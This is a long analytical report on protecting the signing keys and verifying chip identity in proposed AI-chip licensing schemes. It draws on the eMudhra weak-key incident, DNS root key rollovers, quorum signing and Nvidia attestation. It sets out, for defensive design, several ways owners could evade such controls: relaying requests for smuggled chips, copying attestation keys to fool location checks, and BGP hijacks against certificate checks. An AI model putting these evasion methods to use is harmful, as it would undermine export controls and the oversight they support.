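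In May 2025 a second CA, Sectigo (formerly Comodo's certificate business), signed certificates for the same eight weak keys after eMudhra sent it requests made from them. Cross-signing like this lets a newer CA's certificates work on devices that have only an older CA's root. Deleting eMudhra's root from a device would not have been enough to protect it, because a forged certificate could also lead back to Sectigo's root.

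The weak keys also went undetected in two independent audits, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. eMudhra may also have had an early sign of the fault more than sixteen months before Wayne's report. On 29 May 2025 it manually produced revocation lists for six intermediates and signed them with the wrong private key, so nobody could verify them. In its report to Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, eMudhra blamed an incorrect key configuration and too little checking. Mozilla's file on the 2026 case links to that report. eMudhra had made six website intermediates a month earlier, but it is not confirmed that these were the same six. If they were, two keys with one label would be an obvious explanation for the error.

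### How quickly the browsers reacted

Browser makers can now send out lists of blocked certificates without releasing a new browser version, so the fix took hours this time, compared with the week Mozilla needed after the Comodo break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Wayne reports the keys. Google blocks the intermediates in Chrome that evening, and Mozilla follows in Firefox a few hours later |
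| 19 October | Apple blocks twelve certificates on its devices. The makers of other software learn of the problem |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks the intermediates. Mozilla announces the incident and removes the eMudhra root above them, and Google says Chrome will drop it too |
| 22 October | eMudhra says it will leave the website certificate business |
| 23 October | Apple blocks the same eMudhra root |

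Apple's twelve certificates were probably the eMudhra and Sectigo versions of the six website intermediates. eMudhra's chairman, V. Srinivasan, said the company itself revoked the affected certificates within 14 hours of the discovery.

The blocks came seventeen months after the keys were first exposed, so someone could have used the keys before then. There is good evidence that nobody used them to forge website certificates that the main browsers would have accepted. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari require proof that a website certificate is in a public log, a system called certificate transparency (CT). The logs contained no certificates from these intermediates for the whole period. An attacker could have kept a forged certificate out of the logs, but those browsers would then have rejected it.

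This evidence does not cover software that skips the CT check. It also does not cover the two code-signing keys, because the browsers' rule applies only to website certificates. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, had seen no malicious use of the keys by 21 October, which is mildly reassuring, but it might have missed an attacker who used a forged certificate against a few servers.

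### The software that had to wait for updates

Most programs that make encrypted connections are not browsers. Helme lists the download tool curl, the version-control program Git, and programs written in Python, Java or Go. By default, most of them read a list of accepted roots from a file and check neither revocation nor CT. When eMudhra and Sectigo revoked the intermediates, these programs kept accepting them.

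Affected programs needed a new list of roots or a built-in block, and there were many separate lists to fix. The maintainers of certifi, the list that many Python programs use, published a new version on 19 October, and a new list for curl followed a day later. Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, Go and Node.js also released updates. FreeBSD and the JavaScript runtime Bun still had fixes pending after most of the others had shipped. Some developers build the list into their programs, so they had to release new versions for users to install.

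Apple's automatic block did not protect curl, Git and several other command-line tools on Macs. These tools use a separate file of roots, according to an Apple warning quoted by Tsai (2026) in a blog post also called *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*. Apple promised to correct the file in a later macOS update. Until then, users could delete the affected roots from it by hand, but that might stop the tools from connecting to some legitimate sites, and the next macOS update might put the roots back.

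An attacker who can intercept the connection could use a forged certificate against these programs. Many developers install tools by downloading a script and running it immediately, with no check except the website's certificate. The attacker could substitute their own script, which often runs with full control of the machine. Automated build servers are exposed in the same way, and they tend to hold passwords and signing keys for other systems.

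Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who helps maintain Go, predicted that the cleanup would be bigger than the one after Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library. Valsorda expected home devices, forgotten servers and unmaintained tools that carry their own copies of the root certificates to take the longest to fix. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that most organizations have no inventory of where those copies are. The problem will not end soon, because eMudhra's original intermediate certificates are valid until April 2040.

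### Broken websites and eMudhra's exit

Blocking the eight intermediates probably broke no websites, because eMudhra said that none of them had issued a certificate to a customer, and the CT logs support this for websites. Removing trust from the rest of eMudhra was more disruptive. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* file includes reports that two Indian government sites, tec.gov.in (a telecom standards body) and udyamregistration.gov.in (small business registration), would not load. Their certificates probably depended on a withdrawn root or intermediate. India's IT ministry set up a special team to investigate and called the effect on India "very limited", according to The New Indian Express' *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident* (2026). Domestic digital signature services, which are a separate business, kept working.

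eMudhra (2026) described its exit as voluntary. Srinivasan cited the cost of compliance and data-sovereignty rules, competition from CAs that issue certificates free of charge, and attention on social media that was "out of proportion" to a business that brought in 1% of revenue. The company's shares had fallen 40% in two days. It promised to keep its revocation services running until every certificate had expired or been replaced, and to give the browser makers a full report on the cause.

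eMudhra's answers did not satisfy Google. In early November the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that eMudhra had not shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome would reject certificates under eMudhra's remaining root unless a public log had recorded them by 16 November. Existing customers could therefore keep their certificates until they moved elsewhere. The cutoff uses the log's timestamp, not the start date that eMudhra writes, so eMudhra could not avoid it by back-dating certificates, as WoSign had done with its SHA-1 certificates.

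That caution proved reasonable, because in November eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates, bringing the total to sixteen. These used RSA, an older kind of key. According to Krčmář, eMudhra found no sign that the keys were weak, but sensitive parts of them had passed through an ordinary computer's memory as they moved between HSMs, and the company couldn't prove that it had handled them safely. Unlike the first eight, some of these intermediates had issued certificates to customers. eMudhra said it had replaced those certificates or moved the customers elsewhere. Microsoft also withdrew its trust in eMudhra, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

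By 30 October eMudhra had appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an external reviewer (webindia123, *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident*, 2026). As of early December, KPMG does not appear to have published any findings. Mozilla's case was still open on 10 November, with two requests for information outstanding. Most of what is known about the cause so far comes from eMudhra itself.

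### What a licensing authority should take from the case

A weak licensing key would be harder to notice than eMudhra's and harder to replace. Chip owners would have the public key, and some would have reason to test it for weaknesses and keep any they found secret. The chips in Petrie's designs are closer to curl than to Chrome, since they check a signature but not a log or a blocklist. The public key in the 2025 design is also permanent. The authority should therefore have outsiders test its public key, and confirm that it matches the key the HSM originally made, before a chipmaker puts it into any chip. It should rehearse with throwaway keys and destroy them afterwards. It should also be wary of moving keys between countries, which eMudhra was preparing to do when this happened. A scheme run by several governments would probably face the same demands for local control. Giving each site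 its own key would avoid the transfers, but the chips would then have to accept more keys, any of which might be weak.

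## How should the keys that sign chip licenses be protected?

Anyone who copies a licensing authority's private key can license every chip that accepts the matching public key. One ordinary computer could sign the licenses for 10,000 chips. Under Petrie's 2025 design, if each chip had 1,000 security blocks, they would use about 20 million signatures a day, or some 230 a second.

If every copy of the key were lost, nobody could sign another license, and the chips would stop for good once their current allowances ran out. Petrie considers both accidental loss and a saboteur trying to delete the key. The authority could also generate a weak key, as eMudhra did, and anyone who thought to test the public key could then recover the private key.

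Keeping fewer copies of a signing key makes it harder to steal but easier to lose. Several of the available defenses reduce one of these risks but increase the other.

### Hardware modules and backups

Petrie recommends keeping the key in certified hardware security modules (HSMs). An intruder who can't copy a key from an HSM may still get the HSM to sign with it, as happened at DigiNotar. In some circumstances, the intruder can then use those signatures to compute one the HSM never made. In September 2026, researchers forged a signature this way for a 1,024-bit RSA key in an HSM, without extracting the key. The attacker first has the HSM sign about four billion chosen inputs, according to Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*.

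Four billion requests would stand out at most CAs, but an authority that signed two billion licenses a day, as the 2025 design implies for a million chips, would handle that many in two days. The attack doesn't apply to ECDSA, the algorithm in that design, and it fails if the HSM computes the hash of each message itself. It would still be sensible to set up the HSM to accept only complete licenses and hash them itself.

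HSMs also wear out or are discontinued. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the key that signs the top level of the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. It generated a replacement key in 2023 but abandoned the replacement because the HSM had reached the end of its life, according to ICANN slides published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. No DNS server relied on the 2023 key yet, so ICANN could generate another. A licensing authority with its public key in a million chips would have to move the private key into the next model of HSM, and eMudhra's keys went bad during a move like that.

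Against loss, Petrie suggests encrypted backups in several places. Each full copy gives a thief another target, but the authority can split the backup instead. To split a private key d so that any two of three people can recover it, the authority picks a random number a and gives the three people the values f(1), f(2) and f(3) of the line

f(x) = d + ax,

with the arithmetic modulo a prime. Any two points fix the line, so the first two people can compute d as 2f(1) − f(2). One point alone reveals nothing, because every possible d fits it with some value of a. ICANN has divided its backup of the DNS root key among seven keyholders, according to PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN*.

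Recovering a split key puts the whole key back into one device. That is acceptable after a disaster, but an authority that did it for every license would gain very little from splitting the key.

### Quorum signing

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each license. This is called quorum signing, and the choice of fraction matters a lot.

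Suppose that each of n holders has an independent probability p of losing its key to a thief in a given year, and that a license needs k signatures. The thief succeeds with at least k keys, which has probability

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. The authority, on the other hand, can't sign when more than n − k holders are unavailable. The table takes 5% for both risks.

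| Signatures needed | Yearly chance that a thief can issue licenses | Share of time when nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Three of five | 0.116% | 0.116% |

Requiring every key holder to sign gives the best protection against theft but the worst availability, with signing impossible for the equivalent of 52 days a year. A two-of-three rule is better than a single signer on both measures, and a three-of-five rule is better still. Outages matter less if licenses last longer than a typical outage. The outage figures cover only accidental absences. Deliberate refusal to sign is a separate problem that depends on who the holders are.

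The table covers one year, but chips last for several, and thieves can collect keys over that time if nobody notices the thefts. Over five years, each holder's chance of a theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The chance that thieves end up with at least two of the three keys is then 13%, compared with 3.6% if they had to steal two in the same year.

Holders can recover most of that difference if they share one key instead of each having their own. Existing protocols let several holders jointly produce an ordinary ECDSA signature without any of them seeing the whole private key. Each year the holders can add the values of a new random line g(x) = bx to their shares. Since g(0) = 0, the private key stays the same, but a share stolen last year can't be combined with one stolen this year. Joint signing would also suit chips that check only one public key, since the result looks like any other signature.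 For the same reason, though, nobody could tell which holders had signed a suspicious license by examining it.

### When the holders fail together

All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. If they all buy the same model of HSM, or follow the same script when they create their keys, a single flaw could expose every key at once. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of finding and using such a flaw, on top of the separate 5% risks. The chance of theft then rises from 0.725% to 1.7% under a two-of-three rule. Under three of three it rises about 80-fold, from 0.0125% to 1.01%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared flaw.

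The 1% figure is made up, but shared failures do happen. One faulty script seems to have caused the weakness in all eight of eMudhra's weak keys. ICANN planned to replace the DNS root key in 2021, but the pandemic kept everybody away from its key-signing ceremonies at once. ICANN then had to generate a new key because it was changing its HSMs. Neither the pandemic nor the HSM change exposed a key, but both delayed the replacement for years.

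Quorum members should therefore buy HSMs from different makers, write their own software and work in different places. This costs more, and the members would have to test that their systems produce compatible signatures. But in practice I expect pressure towards one approved device and one approved procedure, because those are easier to audit.

### Separate keys for batches of chips

With a million chips on one key and a 5% yearly risk of compromise, there is a 5% chance each year of losing control of all of them. If the authority follows Petrie's suggestion and gives each batch of 50,000 chips its own key, with the same independent risk for each of the twenty, losing all of them in one year becomes practically impossible. But the chance of losing at least one batch in a year is 64%, and the average number of exposed chips is still 50,000. If all twenty private keys sit on the same signing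 servers, separate keys no longer protect against losing every chip at once, because one intruder can use them all.

A batch of 50,000 is also larger than the 10,000 chips that the 2025 design aims to keep out of unauthorized hands. The chipmaker could address this by mixing batches in each delivery. A buyer with 10,000 chips from twenty batches could then run only about 500 of them with one stolen key.

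The difficulty is in manufacturing. Petrie wants the public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes with the same patterned masks that print the rest of the circuit. Each new key would need at least one new mask. Writing the key into one-time fuses after manufacture would be cheaper, but Petrie prefers mask ROM because someone could write the wrong key into the fuses, by mistake or on purpose.

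### Testing a key before it goes into a chip

A public key built into silicon has to be right the first time. Known methods can find any private key smaller than N from its public key in roughly √N steps, so outside testers could rule out every private key below 2^80 in about a trillion steps, a modest amount of work for modern computers. A properly random 256-bit key has about a 1 in 2^176 chance of being that small, so the test would practically never reject a good key.

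Such tests find only the weaknesses that somebody thinks to look for. For example, a faulty generator that chose among a million scattered values would produce keys that look normal. The authority can protect itself better by having several parties create the key together. Each of three parties picks a random number, d₁, d₂ or d₃, on its own equipment and publishes the matching point on the curve. The public key is the sum of the three points, and the private key is d₁ + d₂ + d₃, which nobody has to compute. If even one of the numbers is random and secret, so is the total. Each party must commit to its point before it sees the others, or the last one could choose a point that cancels the rest and control the key.

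Outsiders should also check that the public key in the chip matches the tested private key, because a saboteur who replaced the public key in the design files could sign licenses that the chip would accept without stealing the private key. The key holders can sign a test message, and the testers can verify it first with the public key in the design files and then on finished chips. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of manufactured chips to look for changes.

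### The chipmaker's key is the real root

In Petrie's firmware design, the chipmaker's key outranks the license key because it signs the firmware that holds the regulator's public key, so protecting only the license key is not enough. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 9.75%. Putting the license key under a two-of-three quorum lowers that to 5.7%. Even a three-of-three rule lowers it only to 5%, because the chipmaker's key accounts for almost all the remaining risk.

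An attacker may not have to steal the chipmaker's key. Petrie points out that an employee could slip a backdoor into official firmware. A mistake could also be enough, since a chip will run any signed release with a version number at or above the minimum in its permanent memory. If a release has a hole in its license check, an owner who stays on that release can exploit the hole indefinitely.

To deal with bad releases, Petrie proposes raising the minimum firmware version after each fix and requiring attestation, a report signed by the chip that shows which firmware it accepts. Chips could also require more than one signature on the firmware. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on a more ambitious kind of chip, describes a separate processor that checks compliance, with rules that several parties update and sign together. The chipmaker would then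 no longer be the single root of trust, but only in new chips, because the boot hardware in chips already on the market determines which signatures they check.

### Fixed or replaceable keys

The 2025 design hardwires the license key, so it avoids the chipmaker's firmware key. Nobody, including the authority, can replace the license key by installing new software.

| Event | Public key fixed in the circuit | Public key inside firmware |
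|---|---|---|
| An attacker wants to substitute their own key | They must alter thousands of circuits on each chip | They need the chipmaker's signature |
| A thief copies the license key | The affected chips stay unlocked | An update helps only if the owner installs it |
| The authority loses the license key | The chips stop for good | An update can bring them back |
| Somebody breaks the algorithm | The blocks that use it stop being a barrier | An update can change it, if the boot check is still sound |

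Being able to replace a chip's keys helps much more when a signing key is lost than when it is stolen, because the chip's owner wants the repair after a loss but may refuse it after a theft. The chipmaker could wire spare public keys into the chip and keep the matching private keys offline in separate vaults. The spares would solve the problem of loss without letting anyone load a new key, although each one is another key that could be stolen.

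Chips could also drop old keys without any message from outside. A chip might accept one key for its first year's worth of work and another for the second, so a stolen key would eventually become useless. The chip would need a permanent record of its total work that the owner could not alter. The random nonces in the 2025 design were meant to avoid that kind of memory. Petrie also warns that an attacker might disable the high-voltage source that writes to fuses.

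### Replacing the DNS root key

The DNS root key is probably the best example of replacing a key that millions of systems already hold. Servers called resolvers look up the addresses of domain names, and many check the answers using a chain of signatures that starts with this key. The first key dates from 2010, and ICANN planned to replace it in October 2017. ICANN postponed the change because of confusing signals in the root server system, according to its *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). The delay gave engineers time to contact developers who had left the new key out of their software, as CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018 with little disruption.

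ICANN made the second replacement on 11 October 2026, using a key generated in April 2024. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The old key had been in use for eight years, although its nominal lifetime was five. ICANN plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027.

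Resolvers can learn the new key automatically. The old key signs a list that includes the new key, and a resolver accepts the new key after seeing it there for 30 days. The wait gives the real holder time to object if a thief has used the old key to introduce a false one. This wait would not protect a chip with a hostile owner, who controls every message the chip receives and could block the objection.

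Before the 2026 change of the DNS root key, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key. If 5% of a million licensed chips missed a change of key, 50,000 would stop working. A resolver's operator can install the new key by hand, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes a tool for fetching it. A chip that let its owner do the same could not enforce licensing, because the owner could install their own key and sign their own licenses.

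ICANN's procedures for using the key may be easier to adopt. The root key signs only a set of working keys, which do the daily signing for the next three months. This usually happens at four ceremonies a year, and trusted representatives of the internet community take part. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the date and agenda of each ceremony, including when staff introduce or destroy HSMs. A licensing authority could likewise keep its main key offline and use it only to certify short-lived working keys. Outsiders at the ceremonies might notice an extra copy of a key or an unplanned step.

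However, the chip must be able to check whether a working key has expired. A resolver can check the date, but the security blocks in the 2025 design have no clock, so a working key stolen in 2027 would still unlock them in 2032. The flexHEG memo proposes a clock with its own tamper protection. Without one, the authority could restrict each working key to a particular group of chips, which would limit the damage as batches do.

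### Replacing the algorithm

Changing the signing algorithm is harder than changing the key. The 2026 replacement of the DNS root key kept the same algorithm (APNIC, *Rolling the root key*, 2026). ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) covers a separate proposal to change the algorithm, which received 12 public comments ranging from broad support to technical objections.

A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and ECDSA. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the estimated size of the machine needed to break RSA with 2,048-bit keys fell from a billion physical qubits in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Notebookcheck reported that the 2025 estimate was about one million qubits running for a week. For ECDSA's common P-256 curve, *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) contains a quantum program, with proved limits on its running time and size, that finds the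 private key from the public key with at least 99% probability.

Today's quantum computers are too small to break the keys that sign chip licenses. But chips sold now may work for many years, and an attacker would need to break each key only once to unlock every chip that relies on it.

AI has also reduced the computation needed for ordinary attacks. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results on 1,024-bit RSA. In one, AI agents repeated the September forgery using 391 years of computing on a single processor core, down from 1,380. The calculations took 3.2 days, while the original experiment had lasted five months. Antipov attributes the gain mostly to better code. The agents attacked a software imitation of the signing device, not a real HSM.

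The second result is a method for factoring many keys at once. Nobody has implemented it. Its preparatory step takes about as much computation as breaking one key, and each key then takes about a thirtieth as much. On those figures, breaking twenty keys would take about 1.7 times as much computation as breaking one, so using separate keys for batches would protect much less against factoring than against theft.

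*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that larger keys are still safe from these two methods. US security agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use", but the agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat. There is no public evidence that anyone has broken 2,048-bit RSA, according to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026).

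Moving everything to a newer algorithm is risky too, because a chipmaker cannot replace an algorithm wired into its chips as their only check. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude had helped find an attack on it. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. On the smallest test version, the work needed to break it fell from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards competition, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

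Petrie would therefore mix algorithms on each chip, with some blocks using ECDSA, others using quantum-resistant signatures and a few using no public-key cryptography. Since the chip needs every block working, an attacker who breaks one algorithm must still get past the others. The chip has to require every check to pass, because if passing any one were enough, each extra algorithm would give the attacker another way in.

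Petrie's simplest block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authority keeps a copy. Each license must supply 50 of these bits, which the block selects at random. After about 100 licenses over five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits for the next license. Trying all 2^25 possibilities at one per second would take about a year. Advances in mathematics or quantum computing would not help the attacker, but the authority must guard a secret for every such block on every chip. A thief who copied this large database of secrets could supply the bits that the blocks require.

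## How would a licensing authority know which chip is asking?

Protecting the signing key does little good if the authority signs licenses for the wrong chips. Before signing, it must determine which chip sent the request and who has that chip. CAs face a similar problem with every certificate application, and attackers have fooled them even though a website's rightful owner wants the check to work.

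### How attackers have fooled domain validation

CAs now do most of their checking automatically. A CA asks the applicant to publish a value on the site, and signs the certificate if its server finds the value there.

The weak point is the route that the certificate authority's (CA's) lookup takes. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and they mostly accept each other's announcements without checking them. An attacker with a network can announce a victim's addresses as its own. The CA's lookup then goes to the attacker, who knows the right value to return because they applied for the certificate.

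*Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) describes an attack of this kind that obtained certificates from five leading CAs, the quickest in 35 seconds. Two of the CAs checked with a web request and three by email, and none had any defense. Criminals have used the method too, and one such attack caused about $2 million in direct losses, according to Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry*.

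The remedy is to repeat the lookup from several places. A false route often reaches only part of the internet, so a lookup from another continent may still reach the real site and find the value missing. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit CA, has done this since February 2020. But *F-PKI* (2021) points out that attackers could still apply to a CA that checks from only one place.

The rule therefore had to cover every CA. In August 2024, members of the CA/Browser Forum (2024), where CAs and browser makers agree on minimum standards, voted to require CAs to check from several locations starting on 15 March 2025. Until 15 September 2025, CAs could still issue a certificate when the locations disagreed, according to a notice from the CA SSL.com, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration (MPIC) Arrives*. The Swiss CA SwissSign says the requirement is three locations from March 2026, four from June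 and five from December. The industry is also retiring 11 older domain validation methods that rely on weaker evidence such as letters, phone calls and emails, according to Google's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods*.

Checking a website from extra locations helps because a hijacker rarely controls every route to it. This would not work for a chip, because its owner controls every route to it. The authority therefore needs a signature made inside the chip, which the owner can pass along but not alter.

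### An identity burned into the chip

Nvidia already makes AI chips that can sign such evidence, though the purpose is to let customers who rent them for confidential work check that a chip is genuine before sending it any data. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the H100 does this. Nvidia has published few details, so they relied partly on intercepting messages between its software and the chip.

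During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique private key, called the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. Only a small security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The chip then certifies the attestation key with the device identity key.

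Anyone who wants to check the chip then does the following:

1. They collect a chain of five certificates. These cover the attestation key, the device, the Nvidia unit that provisioned it, the chip model and Nvidia's root. The checker uses its own copy of the root, because the one that arrives comes from driver software that an attacker might control.
2. They ask Nvidia's status service whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain.
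3. They send the chip a nonce, and the chip returns a signed report that includes it. The report also contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
4. They download signed reference files from Nvidia and compare the hashes with the expected values.

A customer can run these checks or leave them to Nvidia's cloud service, which returns a signed result. Intel offers its own verifier, which still gets the reference values and the certificate status from Nvidia. A licensing authority that adopted this system would also depend on Nvidia to tell it which chips are genuine.

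Only the party that checks the report needs a connection to Nvidia, so an isolated data center could send out signed reports with its license requests and the authority could do the lookups. Nvidia's service already gathers much of what an authority would want to know. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service discloses that it collects IP addresses and each chip's unique identity.

### What happens when Nvidia revokes a chip

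The status service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. The sample response in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for one day. If any certificate in the chain is revoked, the check fails, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Nvidia's cloud service fails closed, returning an error instead of a result if the status is unknown or the status service is unreachable.

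A certificate can also have the milder status of being on hold, which triggers a warning, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. Users of Nvidia's software can choose to accept reference files whose certificates are on hold, but that option is off by default.

Revoking a chip's certificate changes the status that Nvidia reports to anyone who checks the chip, but an owner who never checks can keep computing. Under a licensing scheme, the authority would check before issuing each license, so a revoked chip would stop when its allowance ran out. That would give the chipmaker a good deal of power over its customers. Chips of the same model share a certificate higher up the chain, so revoking it would cut off every chip of that model, including those held lawfully.

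### What each license design tells the authority

In Petrie's firmware design, the owner sends the authority a list of device IDs, and each license names one of them. The list doesn't prove that the sender has the chips, since anyone who has seen an ID can copy it, but a license works only on the chip it names. The authority mainly needs a register of who owns each chip, which it could start from the chipmaker's sales records. If a thief applied for a license for a stolen chip, the authority would see that the chip is registered to someone else.

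A registered owner who helps smugglers is harder to stop. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips, ships 100 of them abroad and keeps requesting licenses for all 1,000. Every ID is registered to the company, which can email 100 of the licenses to the new location. Attestation alone doesn't help, because the company can forward the authority's nonce to the smuggled chips and send back their signed reports. The reports will pass, since the chips are genuine and run the right firmware.

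Petrie's 2025 design gives the authority less information about where a request came from, because the request contains only random nonces, which do not identify the chip. If each chip has 1,000 security blocks, the company's 1,000 chips would send a million nonces in each round. The company could add 100,000 nonces from a smuggler's 100 chips, and the authority could not tell them apart. The smuggler's chips would not have to be on the register. Petrie treats how to decide on authorizations as out of scope, and the paper's list of attacks doesn't include passing on requests from other chips.

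One repair would be for each chip to sign its nonces with a key certified by its device identity key. A 256-bit hash of all 1,000 nonces would fit exactly in the 32-byte nonce of an Nvidia attestation report. But whoever requests the report chooses that nonce, so an owner could get a registered chip to sign a smuggled chip's nonces. To prevent this, the chip would have to collect the nonces from its own blocks and refuse to sign any others. Petrie's design requires trust only in the security blocks. This repair would also require trust in the part that collects and signs the nonces, but only to identify the chip, so an attacker who broke that part would still need genuine licenses.

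Some of the backup blocks that Petrie proposes would reveal their identity anyway. One kind makes its nonce from a permanent block ID and a counter. Another relies on a pre-shared secret, so the authority has to know which block sent the request before it can answer. If the authority kept a list of the blocks in each chip, requests from these blocks would identify the chip. Each chip would need many such blocks, because an attacker who disabled them all could make the chip anonymous again.

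| What the request contains | What the authority learns | What a dishonest licensed owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A list of device IDs | Which chips the licenses will work on | Pass licenses to registered chips that it has moved or sold |
| Random nonces | How many licenses the owner wants | Pass on requests from any chip |
| Nonces signed by the chip | Which chip produced them, if its key is still secret | Pass licenses to registered chips that it has moved or sold |
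| Nonces containing a block ID | Which blocks the licenses will work on | Pass licenses to registered chips that it has moved or sold |

### Inspections

Petrie suggests unannounced inspections to find registered chips that have gone missing. The regulator would then stop licensing any chip it could not find. Inspectors could check a random sample. If an owner of 10,000 chips has moved 100 of them, an inspector who picks 300 IDs at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is gone. If the owner has moved only ten, the chance falls to about 26%. Inspections are therefore better at catching large diversions than small ones, which suits a scheme concerned mainly with large numbers of chips.

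The inspector should have each chip sign a new nonce, because the owner could have swapped the labels. The inspector should also connect to each chip directly, because otherwise another machine in the rack could pass the nonce to a chip in a different country.

### Location checks

A location check is cheaper than a visit and can happen far more often. O'Gara and colleagues describe a check in which a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers from the landmark. Repeating the check from several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be.

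An owner can easily delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in any forbidden location they can't rule out. Replies that arrive sooner than expected are more of a problem, because some systems convert time to distance using typical internet speeds. An owner with a private fiber line or a satellite link could then make a chip look closer than it is. Basing the estimate on the speed of light prevents this but gives a much larger area, because light is about a third slower in fiber and cables rarely run straight. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign also adds 150 kilometers to the estimated distance. These checks could probably distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but not one side of a border from the other.

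The cost is modest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would be enough, at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That totals $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer also mentions a successful demonstration on H100 chips. Apart from political objections, the main gap is isolated data centers, whose chips can't answer a server on the internet. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip, so a chip resold to someone in the same city would pass the check.

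A way to recognize a chip without the chipmaker's key would be a useful second check. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test that measures how long each of a chip's processing units takes to reach each region of its memory, and uses the pattern to tell whether the chip is the same one measured before. The test is designed for cloud customers to run themselves. A licensing authority would have to rely on the chip's owner to run it, and the owner could send in old or invented measurements unless an inspector was present.

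### Limits on the number of requests

The simplest check is to count licenses. At the two licenses per block per day that Petrie assumes for the 2025 design, the company's 1,000 chips would need about two million licenses a day. If the authority refused to sign more than that for the company, the company could relay requests from smuggled chips only by giving up some of its own licenses. It might have some to spare, because a block uses up its allowance only when it works. If the company's chips were busy 80% of the time, about 400,000 licenses a day would be left over, enough to run 200 smuggled chips nonstop.

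A tighter limit would catch more of this but would also stop honest owners in busy weeks. Restarts also add to demand, because every block's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power. But even a loose limit keeps an owner from getting more computing than its registered chips could do.

In the firmware design, the authority can count the licenses it issues for each chip. Petrie's sample license lasts a little under seven days at full speed, so an owner who requests one every three days for the same chip must be stockpiling them. Petrie also suggests that, before issuing more licenses, the regulator ask for an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

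### When someone copies a chip's identity

Researchers have shown how to extract attestation keys from some secure processors. An owner who did this to an AI chip could use an ordinary computer to sign reports in the chip's name, with any firmware version and license record they chose.

The owner could then ship the chip abroad and leave the copied key near a landmark server, where it would pass every location check. O'Gara and colleagues say location checks need private keys that the chip's owner can't read. In the firmware design, the licenses would still work only on the chip they named, so the copy's main use would be to hide that chip's location. If the 2025 design relied on signed nonces, the copied key could sign for any smuggled chip. With a limit on licenses per identity, the original chip and every chip using its key would have to share one chip's allowance, so unlocking 10,000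 chips at full speed would take about 10,000 extracted keys.

The authority might notice a copy if one identity answered from two distant places at once, or if a chip's count of used licenses went down. A careful owner could avoid both signs by letting only the copy answer.

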